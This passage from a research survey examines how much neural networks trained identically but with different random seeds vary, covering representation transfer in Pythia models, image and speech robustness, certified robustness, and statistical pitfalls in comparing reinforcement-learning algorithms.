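Copying outputs brought the predictions closer to the teacher's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence fell by more than half in the first run and by more than three quarters in the other two. But accuracy on the mixed questions barely changed, so two networks can make very similar predictions on the pretraining text and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

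Models can pass simpler traits to separately pretrained models through their outputs, though weakly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* gave Pythia-160M models a preference for a particular animal, had them generate lists of numbers, and trained student models, both copies of the teacher's pretrained model and other Pythias, on those lists. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97 per cent of students favoured the animal more than any control student did. When they had different starting weights and a different data order, 19 per cent did, and among these the median rise in the animal's probability was 0.8 points, compared with 35.3 for the same model. The proportion was 47 per cent when they shared only the starting weights and 16 per cent when they shared only the data order.

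### What the copied map leaves out

Yang and Park gave the first weak run extra pretraining without a teacher, and its score stayed at 10 per cent, so the additional steps did not cause the improvement seen with transfer. In another experiment, they used 274 different runs as teachers for one weak run that had scored 7 per cent. Every teacher raised that run's score, including the many that generalised badly, so part of the gain must come from the procedure itself. But teachers that generalised better helped more, and the best raised the score to 32 per cent.

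The transfer also depended on keeping the penalty during fine-tuning. When the researchers copied the map first and then fine-tuned without the penalty, one weak run reached 20 per cent and fell back to 13, and the other reached only 10. A good run scores above 30 per cent without the penalty. The copy must therefore lack something the original has, perhaps in the other layers or in how the network's weights respond to further training.

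The network without linking statements improved as much as the weak runs did, which is some of the best evidence that the map itself matters. Yang and Park also tried adding linking statements late, after pretraining on each group separately. None of the 25 runs scored above 20.5 per cent, and they conclude that late data could not join the two maps. This evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because they came from only five pretrained networks, each fine-tuned five times. More than three quarters of ordinary networks also fail, so five of them would all fail about 28 per cent of the time, or somewhat less often with five attempts each.

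### Holding a network to its own map

A weak run can learn the familiar fine-tuning questions and still fail on the mixed ones. This may happen because it fits the familiar questions by reshaping its map in a way that works only within each group. To test this, the researchers applied the same penalty but used the network's recent state as the target, updating the target at regular intervals. This slowed changes to the map without freezing it.

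Many networks could then no longer learn even the familiar questions. Accuracy on these had been near the maximum for most runs, but now ranged from 10 to 86 per cent. Its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. In normal fine-tuning, runs that generalised badly had also changed their weights more. Both results fit the explanation, although the correlation between weight change and generalisation was only −0.40.

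The penalty offers a way to find good runs without any out-of-distribution examples. When a run that generalised was compared with one that did not, the run that generalised had higher accuracy on familiar questions under the penalty about 95 per cent of the time. But this method requires fine-tuning every candidate, so it cannot identify good runs before fine-tuning. The researchers also did not test it on a fresh set of pretraining runs.

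### A partial replication in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated some of these experiments on the ten Pythia models with 160 million parameters and the ten with 410 million assembled by van der Wal and colleagues. These models had learned ordinary English, so the new task used invented facts about 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The fine-tuning text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included questions that combined the two facts, such as which country the person lived in. The test asked which country each of the other 160 lived in, which a random guess would get right 5 per cent of the time.

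With normal fine-tuning, the smaller Pythia models scored from 21 to 32 per cent and the larger ones from 30 to 54. On 160 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 26 per cent has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so ten equally good models whose answers varied independently should span about 11 points. The smaller models also span 11 points, and their spread may therefore be mostly test-set noise. The larger models span 24 points, about twice what noise alone would give.

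Copying a map worked in both sizes, but only near the output. Each result in the table is the average of four fine-tuning runs. In the control, the penalty's target was the model's own original state instead of the teacher's.

| Recipient | Normal fine-tuning (%) | Control (%) | Copying a strong run's layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 of 12 | 22 | 26 | 40 |
| Pythia-410M, first weak run, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 28 | 34–42 | 47–56 |
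| Pythia-410M, second weak run, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 37 | 31–37 | 48–55 |

The ranges cover two teachers and three penalty strengths. In the smaller model, every run that copied a teacher beat every control run, and the same was true in 22 of the 24 comparisons at these layers in the larger models. Copying outputs again did little, even though the recipients ended up matching the teacher on 92 to 96 per cent of next tokens.

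These gains are much larger than test-set noise, but the researchers found the settings partly by trial and error. They first tried copying layers 8 and 12 with a stronger penalty on the larger model. This never beat the control, and in one case it scored 28 per cent against the control's 40. They then moved to later layers and weaker penalties. Testing these settings on new models or a new task would show whether they carry over.

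It is also unclear what made the teachers strong. The researchers chose them for their scores under the penalty, and one of the two larger teachers had scored only 30 per cent with normal fine-tuning, the same as the weakest recipient. A run's score with normal fine-tuning is evidently a poor guide to whether its map is worth copying. Yang and Park do not identify the weak recipients by seed, so these could include the two larger Pythias whose loss had spiked. In those two cases, copying would have repaired a damaged model instead of improving one that had trained normally but had an unlucky seed.

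The Pythia experiments did not cross starting weights with data orders, and the public models would not have been enough to do so. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a study of how preferences pass between models, reports that the released Pythias meant to differ only in their starting weights had not used different seeds for them, so replacements had to be trained.

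## Image and speech models: real differences or test-set noise

Among the smaller Pythia models, test-set noise alone could explain the gap between the best and worst runs. Researchers disagree about how often this is the case. D'Amour and colleagues argue that runs with equal scores on the standard test often behave differently in practical use, because training leaves that behaviour underspecified. Jordan argues that, for ordinary image classifiers, most of the variation on a fixed test set is luck with those particular images. Both trained the same networks many times, and their measurements differ less than their conclusions.

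### Damaged photographs and an unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests, which change the input in a chosen way to check whether a model still behaves as it should. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and changed only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger classifier, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. For the BiT runs, they varied the seed and also drew the new weights from three different distributions.

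One stress test, ImageNet-C, uses the standard test photographs with artificial damage added, here at the highest strength. The other, ObjectNet, uses new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50, mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) | BiT, mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
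| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The ResNets' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on intact ones. Both tests use the same 50,000 photographs, so the sampling error on the pixelated ones is below 0.2 points, too small to explain a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on the intact photographs also did not predict its accuracy on damaged ones.

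Because the spread of scores on ObjectNet is narrow, the researchers tested whether noise could explain it by calculating how widely the scores would scatter if errors fell on the models at random. Random errors would produce a spread as wide as the real one only 0.2 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and practically never for BiT. On the standard ImageNet test, a spread as wide as the real one would occur by chance 20 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 47 per cent for BiT. These runs therefore give good evidence of real differences on ObjectNet but none on familiar photographs, as Jordan would expect.

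The second experiment used ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Some extra variation is expected, because the new camera supplied only 287 pictures and the standard test had 3,712. D'Amour and colleagues allowed for this and still found a significant difference in spread (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave equally reliable probabilities of disease for each familiar camera, but their reliability differed on the new one.

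A similar experiment with ten skin-condition models gave a less clear result. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but noise could explain the variation in three of the four types tested. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence given four tests.

### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan trained his 60,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 set aside for testing. He repeated all 60,000 runs at several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the average test accuracy was 94.42 per cent and the luckiest runs exceeded 95. Someone who picked one of those runs would seem to have cut errors by a tenth compared with the average run.

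Jordan split the test photographs into two halves of 5,000 to find out whether the gain was real. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. But among runs trained for only four passes through the data, those that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

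The reason is that a fully trained network's errors on different test photographs are almost independent. For example, about 36.2 per cent of the runs classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs should get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test photographs, only five departed from independence by two percentage points or more. A high-scoring run has therefore classified more photographs correctly than usual by chance, which gives it no advantage on new ones.

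### Estimating the real differences

To estimate how much the runs would vary on an endless supply of test images, Jordan splits the variance as Zhou and colleagues did for HANS. He subtracts the part that independent errors would produce and keeps the part that comes from errors that go together. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, out of $n$ images. The estimate of the real variance is

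$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Two invented cases each have four runs and a test of four images. In both cases, exactly two runs are wrong on any given image.

| Run | Bunched errors: images missed | Score | Scattered errors: images missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1.00 | 3 | 0.75 |
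| B | none | 1.00 | 4 | 0.75 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.00 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.00 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.25 |

1. Every $\varepsilon_i$ is 0.5, so each image contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Adding the four contributions and dividing by $n^2 = 16$ gives 0.0625. Independent errors would give the scores this much variance.
3. The actual variance of the scores is 0.25 in the bunched case and 0.0625 in the scattered case.
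4. Subtracting 0.0625 and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.25 for the bunched case and 0 for the scattered one.

All the variation between runs is real when the errors are bunched, but the estimate of real variation is zero when they are scattered, even though two runs scored three times as high as the other two.

For the fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, independent errors alone would give accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs. The observed standard deviation was 0.149, which implies that real differences between runs contributed a standard deviation of only 0.033. After four passes through the training data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with 0.22 expected from independent errors, and real differences contributed 0.52. Independent errors account for about 95 per cent of the variance after full training, whereas they accounted for almost none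 of it on HANS.

The method needs many runs to detect small real differences. With 50 runs instead of 60,000, the observed standard deviation would be uncertain by about 0.015 points, several times the gap between 0.149 and 0.145. The 50 ResNets were therefore too few to detect real differences this small on the standard ImageNet test.

Jordan also shows that some variation in scores between runs is unavoidable. Groups of identically trained networks tend to be calibrated. Of the images that 30 to 40 per cent of runs call a cat, for example, about 30 to 40 per cent are cats. Calibration requires runs to disagree about doubtful images, which makes their scores vary. For a task with two labels, $n$ test images, an average error rate $e$ and no real differences between runs, the variance of the score is about $e/2n$. An error rate of 10 per cent on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of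 0.22 percentage points. The formula closely matched the spread on 511 two-label versions of CIFAR-10, and it can be applied using the error rate from a single run.

Unstable training is an exception, because it can produce real differences between runs. Jordan fine-tuned the smaller and larger versions of BERT 1,000 times each on the MRPC sentence pairs. The smaller version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but only 0.21 after removing test-set noise. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Choosing the best of many runs of the larger BERT, as Dodge and colleagues did, can therefore find a better model, whereas with the smaller one it mostly finds a run that happened to suit the validation examples.

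### The same estimate under distribution shift

Only the other exception matters for D'Amour's argument. Jordan trained a smaller ResNet 1,000 times on ImageNet and applied his estimate to five test sets.

| Test set | Real standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs chosen to match the originals) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 |
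| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

The runs really differ on the three shifted sets, by at least five times as much as on the standard test. Any 50 runs can be expected to include two whose true accuracy on drawings differs by more than a percentage point. Jordan called variance between runs "harmless and inevitable" in the full title of the paper's first version, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023). In the version published in 2024, Jordan used a neutral title and named distribution shift as a case where the paper's main conclusion fails.

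These differences are real, but they may be too small to matter. They are about a tenth of the spread that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated photographs, and far smaller than the 66-point gap between BERT models on subject-object swaps.

### Six runs of a speech recogniser

A recent experiment with speech found a much larger effect. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, using 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks and six seeds. The usual measure for such systems is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

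On new audiobook recordings, the six runs' error rates lay within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers with many accents and microphones, they spanned 8.57 points. The width of this second range is more important than the order of the runs. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, but differences as small as 0.04 points make the audiobook order close to arbitrary, and such a reversal would happen one time in six if the two orders were unrelated. Harder audiobook recordings raised the spread only modestly, so the unfamiliar kind of speech seems to matter more than difficulty.

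Ginjala and colleagues checked for test-set noise by enlarging the set of Common Voice recordings with known accents from 2,333 to 8,998. For each seed, they divided the highest error rate of any accent group by the lowest. The larger test set made the uncertainty from the choice of recordings nine times smaller, but the standard deviation of this ratio between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. If the choice of recordings had caused the spread between seeds, the spread should have shrunk much more.

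The accent result, however, does not show that some seeds treat accents less equally. The ratio between groups closely followed the overall error rate (correlation 0.94), and after the researchers adjusted for this, only 4 per cent of the ratio's variance between seeds remained. There is better evidence of unequal treatment for ethnicity, measured on another collection, Fair-Speech, where the gap between groups, divided by the overall error rate, kept 81 per cent of its variance after the same adjustment. Every version of the system had its highest error rate for Black and African-American speakers, and that rate ranged over 4.68 points across seeds. The usual error bar for a single run, which reflects only the choice of recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

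The researchers compared the size of this effect with that of a design choice, how strongly the system compresses the audio before the language model receives it. They trained the system with three seeds at each of three compression levels. The seed accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8 per cent. For the gender and age gaps, by contrast, compression accounted for about 90 per cent.

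More varied training data weakened the effect. With 960 hours of speech, including less clear recordings, the seed outweighed compression on 6 of 30 measures, compared with 23 of 30 with the original 460 hours. Training for three passes over those 460 hours instead of one widened the spread. A larger version of the system, trained with three seeds, showed a milder form of the same contrast, with a range of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

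Six runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but the difference between 0.04 and 8.57 points is far too large for that imprecision to matter. The experiment supports D'Amour's position and does not contradict Jordan's, since Jordan also found real differences on unfamiliar inputs.

### Real differences on familiar images

Runs can also differ on familiar images if the test measures something other than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) examined certified robustness. This is the share of images for which a program can prove that no change of up to $\epsilon$ in each pixel alters the network's answer.

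One study trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Accuracy varied little among the MNIST networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because training stopped as soon as a network reached 99.4 per cent on the test set. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, a program could certify 54 per cent of the images on average, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points.

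Le and Cao tested 100 images per network, which gives a sampling error of at most 5 points, so most of the MNIST spread must be real. To confirm this, they used Jordan's method and split the images into two halves. On MNIST, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97 at every value of $\epsilon$, so networks that did better on one half also tended to do better on the other. For the accuracy of Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers, the correlation was about 0.03.

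On the Mars pictures, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on $\epsilon$. Le and Cao take this as a sign that a seed's robustness may not carry over to new images. A simpler explanation is that the real differences were smaller and each half had only 50 pictures. At most values of $\epsilon$, the standard deviation between the Mars networks was about 5 or 6 points, hardly more than the sampling error. At the largest $\epsilon$, it was 11.8 points and the correlation was 0.73. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is also compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao doubt that more test images would help with variance in certified robustness. They are right about MNIST, but more Mars pictures would probably show more clearly which seeds are better.

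The standard deviation of 28.9 points also exaggerates how much the MNIST networks differ. As $\epsilon$ rose from 0.006 to 0.008, the average score fell from 82 to 22 per cent, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a spread of only about 0.001 in the size of change the networks tolerate, around an average of roughly 0.007. Some networks may also have scored lower just because they were harder to check, since the program stopped working on a proof after five minutes.

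Image generators also show real differences between training runs on familiar data. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained one generator 25 times on ImageNet and scored each run with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. The scores averaged 34.7 with a standard deviation of 0.44, about three times the variation from drawing new images from a finished generator. Larger models and longer training did not reduce the standard deviation below about 1 per cent of the average score.

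In relative terms, this is not far from Jordan's result. The standard deviation of 0.44 is 1.3 per cent of the generators' average FID, while Jordan's 0.033 points is 0.6 per cent of his classifiers' average error rate. The differences between generators are easier to detect because resampling adds very little noise to FID, whereas the sampling noise in a test of 10,000 right-or-wrong answers is too large to see a difference of that size.

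### What remains in dispute

The two positions are compatible on accuracy for familiar images, because D'Amour and colleagues' argument starts from runs that score alike there. The evidence from speech and certified robustness does limit Jordan's statement that all seeds perform almost equally. The statement holds for the average accuracy of stable, fully trained classifiers, but someone who needs a speech recogniser to serve every group equally well cannot rely on it.

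Jordan and D'Amour and colleagues disagree more about what to do about the variation. Jordan calls it useless to retrain a CIFAR-10 classifier in search of a better one. D'Amour and colleagues want developers to add requirements that separate good runs from bad, and to test for them. This can produce a generally better model only if runs that pass one stress test also tend to pass others, and on images they mostly do not. Across Jordan's 1,000 classifiers, accuracy on ObjectNet explained 0.1 per cent of the variance in accuracy on drawings. The highest figure for any two test sets was 14 per cent, for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many drawings. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found little relation between a run's accuracy on one kind of image damage and its accuracy on another. Choosing among seeds can therefore help meet a specific, known requirement, but it offers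 little protection against changes that developers did not test.

The cause is also unsettled. Underspecification does not predict which inputs will reveal the differences or how large they will be. Jordan calls the link between distribution shift and variance unexplained, though he cites a theory that fits his results. In a simple model, if a feature is always zero in the training data, its weight never receives a gradient and keeps its random starting value, which affects the answers only when the feature appears in a test. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ginjala and colleagues started every run from the same weights. When they retrained four of the seeds without dropout, most of the spread remained, so data order is the most likely source, with GPU rounding as a possible contributor.

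## Deep reinforcement learning: one algorithm, two different learning curves

Apart from a few game-playing agents, every network described so far learned from a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns from the rewards that its own actions bring. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$. Training tries to maximise the expected return, which is the total reward in an episode, such as one game:

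$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the episodes that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ produces, so changing the weights also changes the data the agent learns from next.

Chance differences between runs can grow because an agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and a small bonus for every step it stays upright. An agent that happens to learn to stay upright without moving forward can collect the bonus for a thousand steps. Most of its new data then comes from such episodes, which contain little information about hopping. In ordinary supervised training, lucky and unlucky runs are trained on the same examples.

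### Ten runs in two groups of five

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah to run. They trained it ten times with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which plot return against training time, within each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the scatter of the runs, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, present the same figures, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

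There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If a test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, it should find a significant difference in about six of them, even though all ten runs come from one algorithm. So it matters how the researchers chose their split. Islam and colleagues write that they averaged the groups "randomly", which suggests a single draw. But they also describe their aim as finding out whether significant differences were possible, and neither paper's account of the experiment gives the number of splits tried. A p-value as low as 0.0016 should come up about once in 600 random splits. If someone tried all 126 splits and kept the most extreme, the chance of getting a p-value that low could be as high as one in five.

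The test is also unusual because Islam and colleagues averaged t-tests over the whole of training, apparently averaging t and p separately. Another of their comparisons has an average t of −0.13 and a p-value of 0.23, whereas a single test with a t so close to zero would have a p-value of about 0.9. The points along a learning curve are far from independent, because a run that is ahead at one update is usually still ahead at the next. The averaged p-value is still informative, because doubling the average of several valid p-values gives a valid p-value, however closely the tests are related. Here that would be 0.0032. A more serious problem would arise if the tests counted several episodes from each run as separate observations, which Islam and colleagues appear to have done in another comparison. The p-value would then be too small, because the same chance events in training affect every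 episode from a run.

On Hopper, the same procedure found no significant difference (p = 0.18). The experiment therefore shows that two five-run averages of one algorithm can look very different, but it does not measure how often this happens.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often a statistical test finds a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG, another algorithm for controlling simulated robots, on HalfCheetah. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found a significant difference slightly more often than the expected 5 per cent of the time. The excess may have arisen because the scores seemed to form two clusters instead of a bell curve.

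Such false positives are easy to mistake for progress. In another example, Colas and colleagues ran the same DDPG program under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", using five seeds for each, and found that Algo1 was significantly better (p = 0.031).

### Rankings that five runs cannot settle

Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms on four simulated robots, running each combination five times. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, a 95 per cent confidence interval.

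| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 1,255 (999–1,464) | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607–2,370) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901–2,174) | 2,285 (1,246–3,235) | 3,072 (2,957–3,183) | 2,926 (2,514–3,361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21–46) | 50 (42–55) | 214 (141–287) | 107 (101–118) |

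The intervals overlap in 11 of the 24 possible comparisons between two algorithms on the same robot. On HalfCheetah, TRPO is clearly last, but five runs are too few to rank the other three. On Hopper and Walker2d, ACKTR's interval overlaps all the others, so it could plausibly be first or last. Two algorithms with overlapping intervals may still differ, and a direct test of the difference is more likely to detect this. Henderson and colleagues ran such a test for ACKTR and DDPG on Walker2d, but ACKTR's 44 per cent lead was not significant (p = 0.33), and the interval for the difference ran from −81 to 112 per cent.

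Some differences between algorithms are large enough to show despite the variation between runs. TRPO beats the other three algorithms on Swimmer and loses to all of them on HalfCheetah, so a paper that tested only one of these robots could rank TRPO best or worst, depending on the robot, even with good statistics. Results also depend on the implementation. Three published implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings on HalfCheetah, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

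The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Henderson and colleagues calculated them with the bootstrap, which treats the observed scores as if they were all the possible scores. It averages five scores drawn at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the averages sets the interval. Five runs often miss the best and worst outcomes, and resampling cannot add them. In Colas and colleagues' experiment with 42 runs, a bootstrap test on two groups of five found a false difference about 10 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The gap between TRPO and PPO on Hopper, where the intervals are only 7 points apart, is therefore doubtful too.

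### Real differences that small experiments miss

Few runs also make it easy to overlook a real improvement. The probability that a test detects a difference of a given size is called its power. Colas and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and another that adds noise to its weights. Five runs of the first averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and five runs of the second averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990. Welch's t is the difference divided by its standard error:

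$$t = \frac{4905 - 3523}{\sqrt{1341^2/5 + 990^2/5}} \approx 1.85$$

The p-value is 0.1, so the lead of nearly 40 per cent is not statistically significant. Colas and colleagues calculate that if the true difference is as large as the observed one, a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, would miss it 51 per cent of the time with five runs of each version and 19 per cent with ten. For the two-sided test that produced the p-value of 0.1, the same method gives miss rates of about 68 and 31 per cent.

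With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, a significant difference. Colas and colleagues report p = 0.0037, but their published means and standard deviations imply about 0.01.

Planning an experiment this way requires an estimate of the standard deviation, and a few pilot runs give a poor one. If the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations, detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes 17 runs of each algorithm, again with a one-sided test. But if a pilot of five runs underestimates the standard deviation by 40 per cent, which is within the normal range of error, the calculation gives only 7. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, four times as many as most papers at the time used for their final results.

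### One trained agent, many different scores

So far, each run has counted as a single score, but a trained agent's score varies from one play of a game to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination, and had each trained agent play its game 100 times.

On Breakout, the scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first level, with an average of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, single games had a standard deviation of about 100 points, and one agent's average over ten games would have a standard error of about 32. Two equally good agents could easily look different after so few games. On Q\*bert, agents trained with one of the algorithms tended to score either high or low, and the average of 2,425 was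 among their least likely scores. On Space Invaders, the two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of different agents, so the seeds did produce agents that performed differently in that game.

Playing more games reduces the noise within each agent but does not reduce the differences between agents. *Memory or a Clock?* puts this into a formula. If $n_s$ runs each play $n_r$ games on each of $n_m$ maps, and other experiments use the same maps, the variance of the overall average is

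$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}$$

The first term comes from real differences between seeds, the second from different seeds doing well on different maps, and the third from chance in the games. Only more training runs shrink the first term. Based on 30 runs each of agents with and without a memory component, the study estimates that about ten pairs of runs would detect a true difference of 10 percentage points in final success. If each run is scored only on whether it learned the task, detecting the same difference takes about a hundred pairs.

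In that study, running more seeds would not have revealed why the agents with memory did better. They succeeded 25 points more often than those without it, a difference far too large to be seed noise. But a memory-free network of the same size came within 3.3 points of them on new maps once it received the number of steps elapsed in the episode, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from being able to keep track of time.

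How a policy chooses its actions during testing can matter just as much. A policy gives every action a probability, and the tester can either sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) describes a policy that, on new game levels, scored 5.1 times as much as random play when its actions were sampled and less than random play when it always took the most likely action.

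### A hundred runs of five Atari algorithms

Most comparisons cover many games, so running more seeds takes a lot of computation. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, estimate that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They therefore studied Atari 100k, a less computationally demanding benchmark in which an agent plays each of 26 games for only two to three hours. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

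Rescaling makes scores on different games comparable by setting random play to 0 and an average human player to 1. Papers on Atari 100k usually averaged the runs for each game and reported the median over the 26 games. This median varies a lot because it depends on only the two middle games. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50 to 100 runs are needed to estimate it precisely, while most published results used three or five. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival algorithm.

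"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose four runs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 on one game and 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 9.0 on another. The ordinary mean is 1.6, mostly because of the 9.0. The interquartile mean averages 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, which gives 0.575, and it would be the same if the 9.0 had been 1.4.

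Agarwal and colleagues calculate a confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs and recalculates the interquartile mean. It resamples each game separately, so every game keeps the same number of scores. With 26 games and ten runs, the bootstrap draws on 260 scores instead of ten, so it needs fewer runs than Colas and colleagues recommend for a single task. In tests against 200 runs of one algorithm, the intervals were accurate with about ten or more runs but too narrow with three.

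The interquartile mean can miss variation between seeds. It discards the lowest quarter of scores, which can include every failure if one run in five fails completely on every game. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which would reveal these failures.

They then re-examined published rankings on several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Published claim | Result of the reanalysis |
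|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | OTR beats DER | DER may be better |
| Atari 100k | CURL beats DER | DER is better when both use the same scoring procedure |
| Atari, full training | M-IQN beats Rainbow | The intervals overlap heavily |
| Atari, full training | C51 clearly beats DQN | The intervals overlap for DQN with a newer optimiser |
| DeepMind Control (simulated robots) | New algorithms beat earlier ones | Most do not consistently rank above the ones they claimed to beat |
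| Procgen (16 games with generated levels) | UCB-DrAC beats PLR | UCB-DrAC has a 40–50 per cent chance of doing better on a random game |

Seed variance does not explain all of these changes. CURL's published score used the best result during training, while DER's used the result at the end, and DER scored far above CURL when the researchers applied CURL's procedure to it. The change of optimiser also contributed to the difference for DQN. The Procgen figure is the chance that one run of the first algorithm beats one run of the second on a randomly chosen game, so an algorithm that is certainly better on average could still have a figure of only 60 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues found that several claimed improvements on Procgen had figures between 50 and 70 per cent, so these improvements may have been real but small.

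Researchers have adopted these tools more readily than they have added runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) resampled its Atari results 50,000 times to calculate its intervals, but it had only three runs for each of 56 games, and more resampling cannot compensate for having so few runs.

### Identical seeds and fixed data

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, removed every source of randomness except the seed. Their platform trains simulated drones and synchronises the agent with the physics simulation, so that each action takes effect at the next physics update. In a more common setup, the two exchange messages with varying delays, and repeated flights with the same commands gradually diverge.

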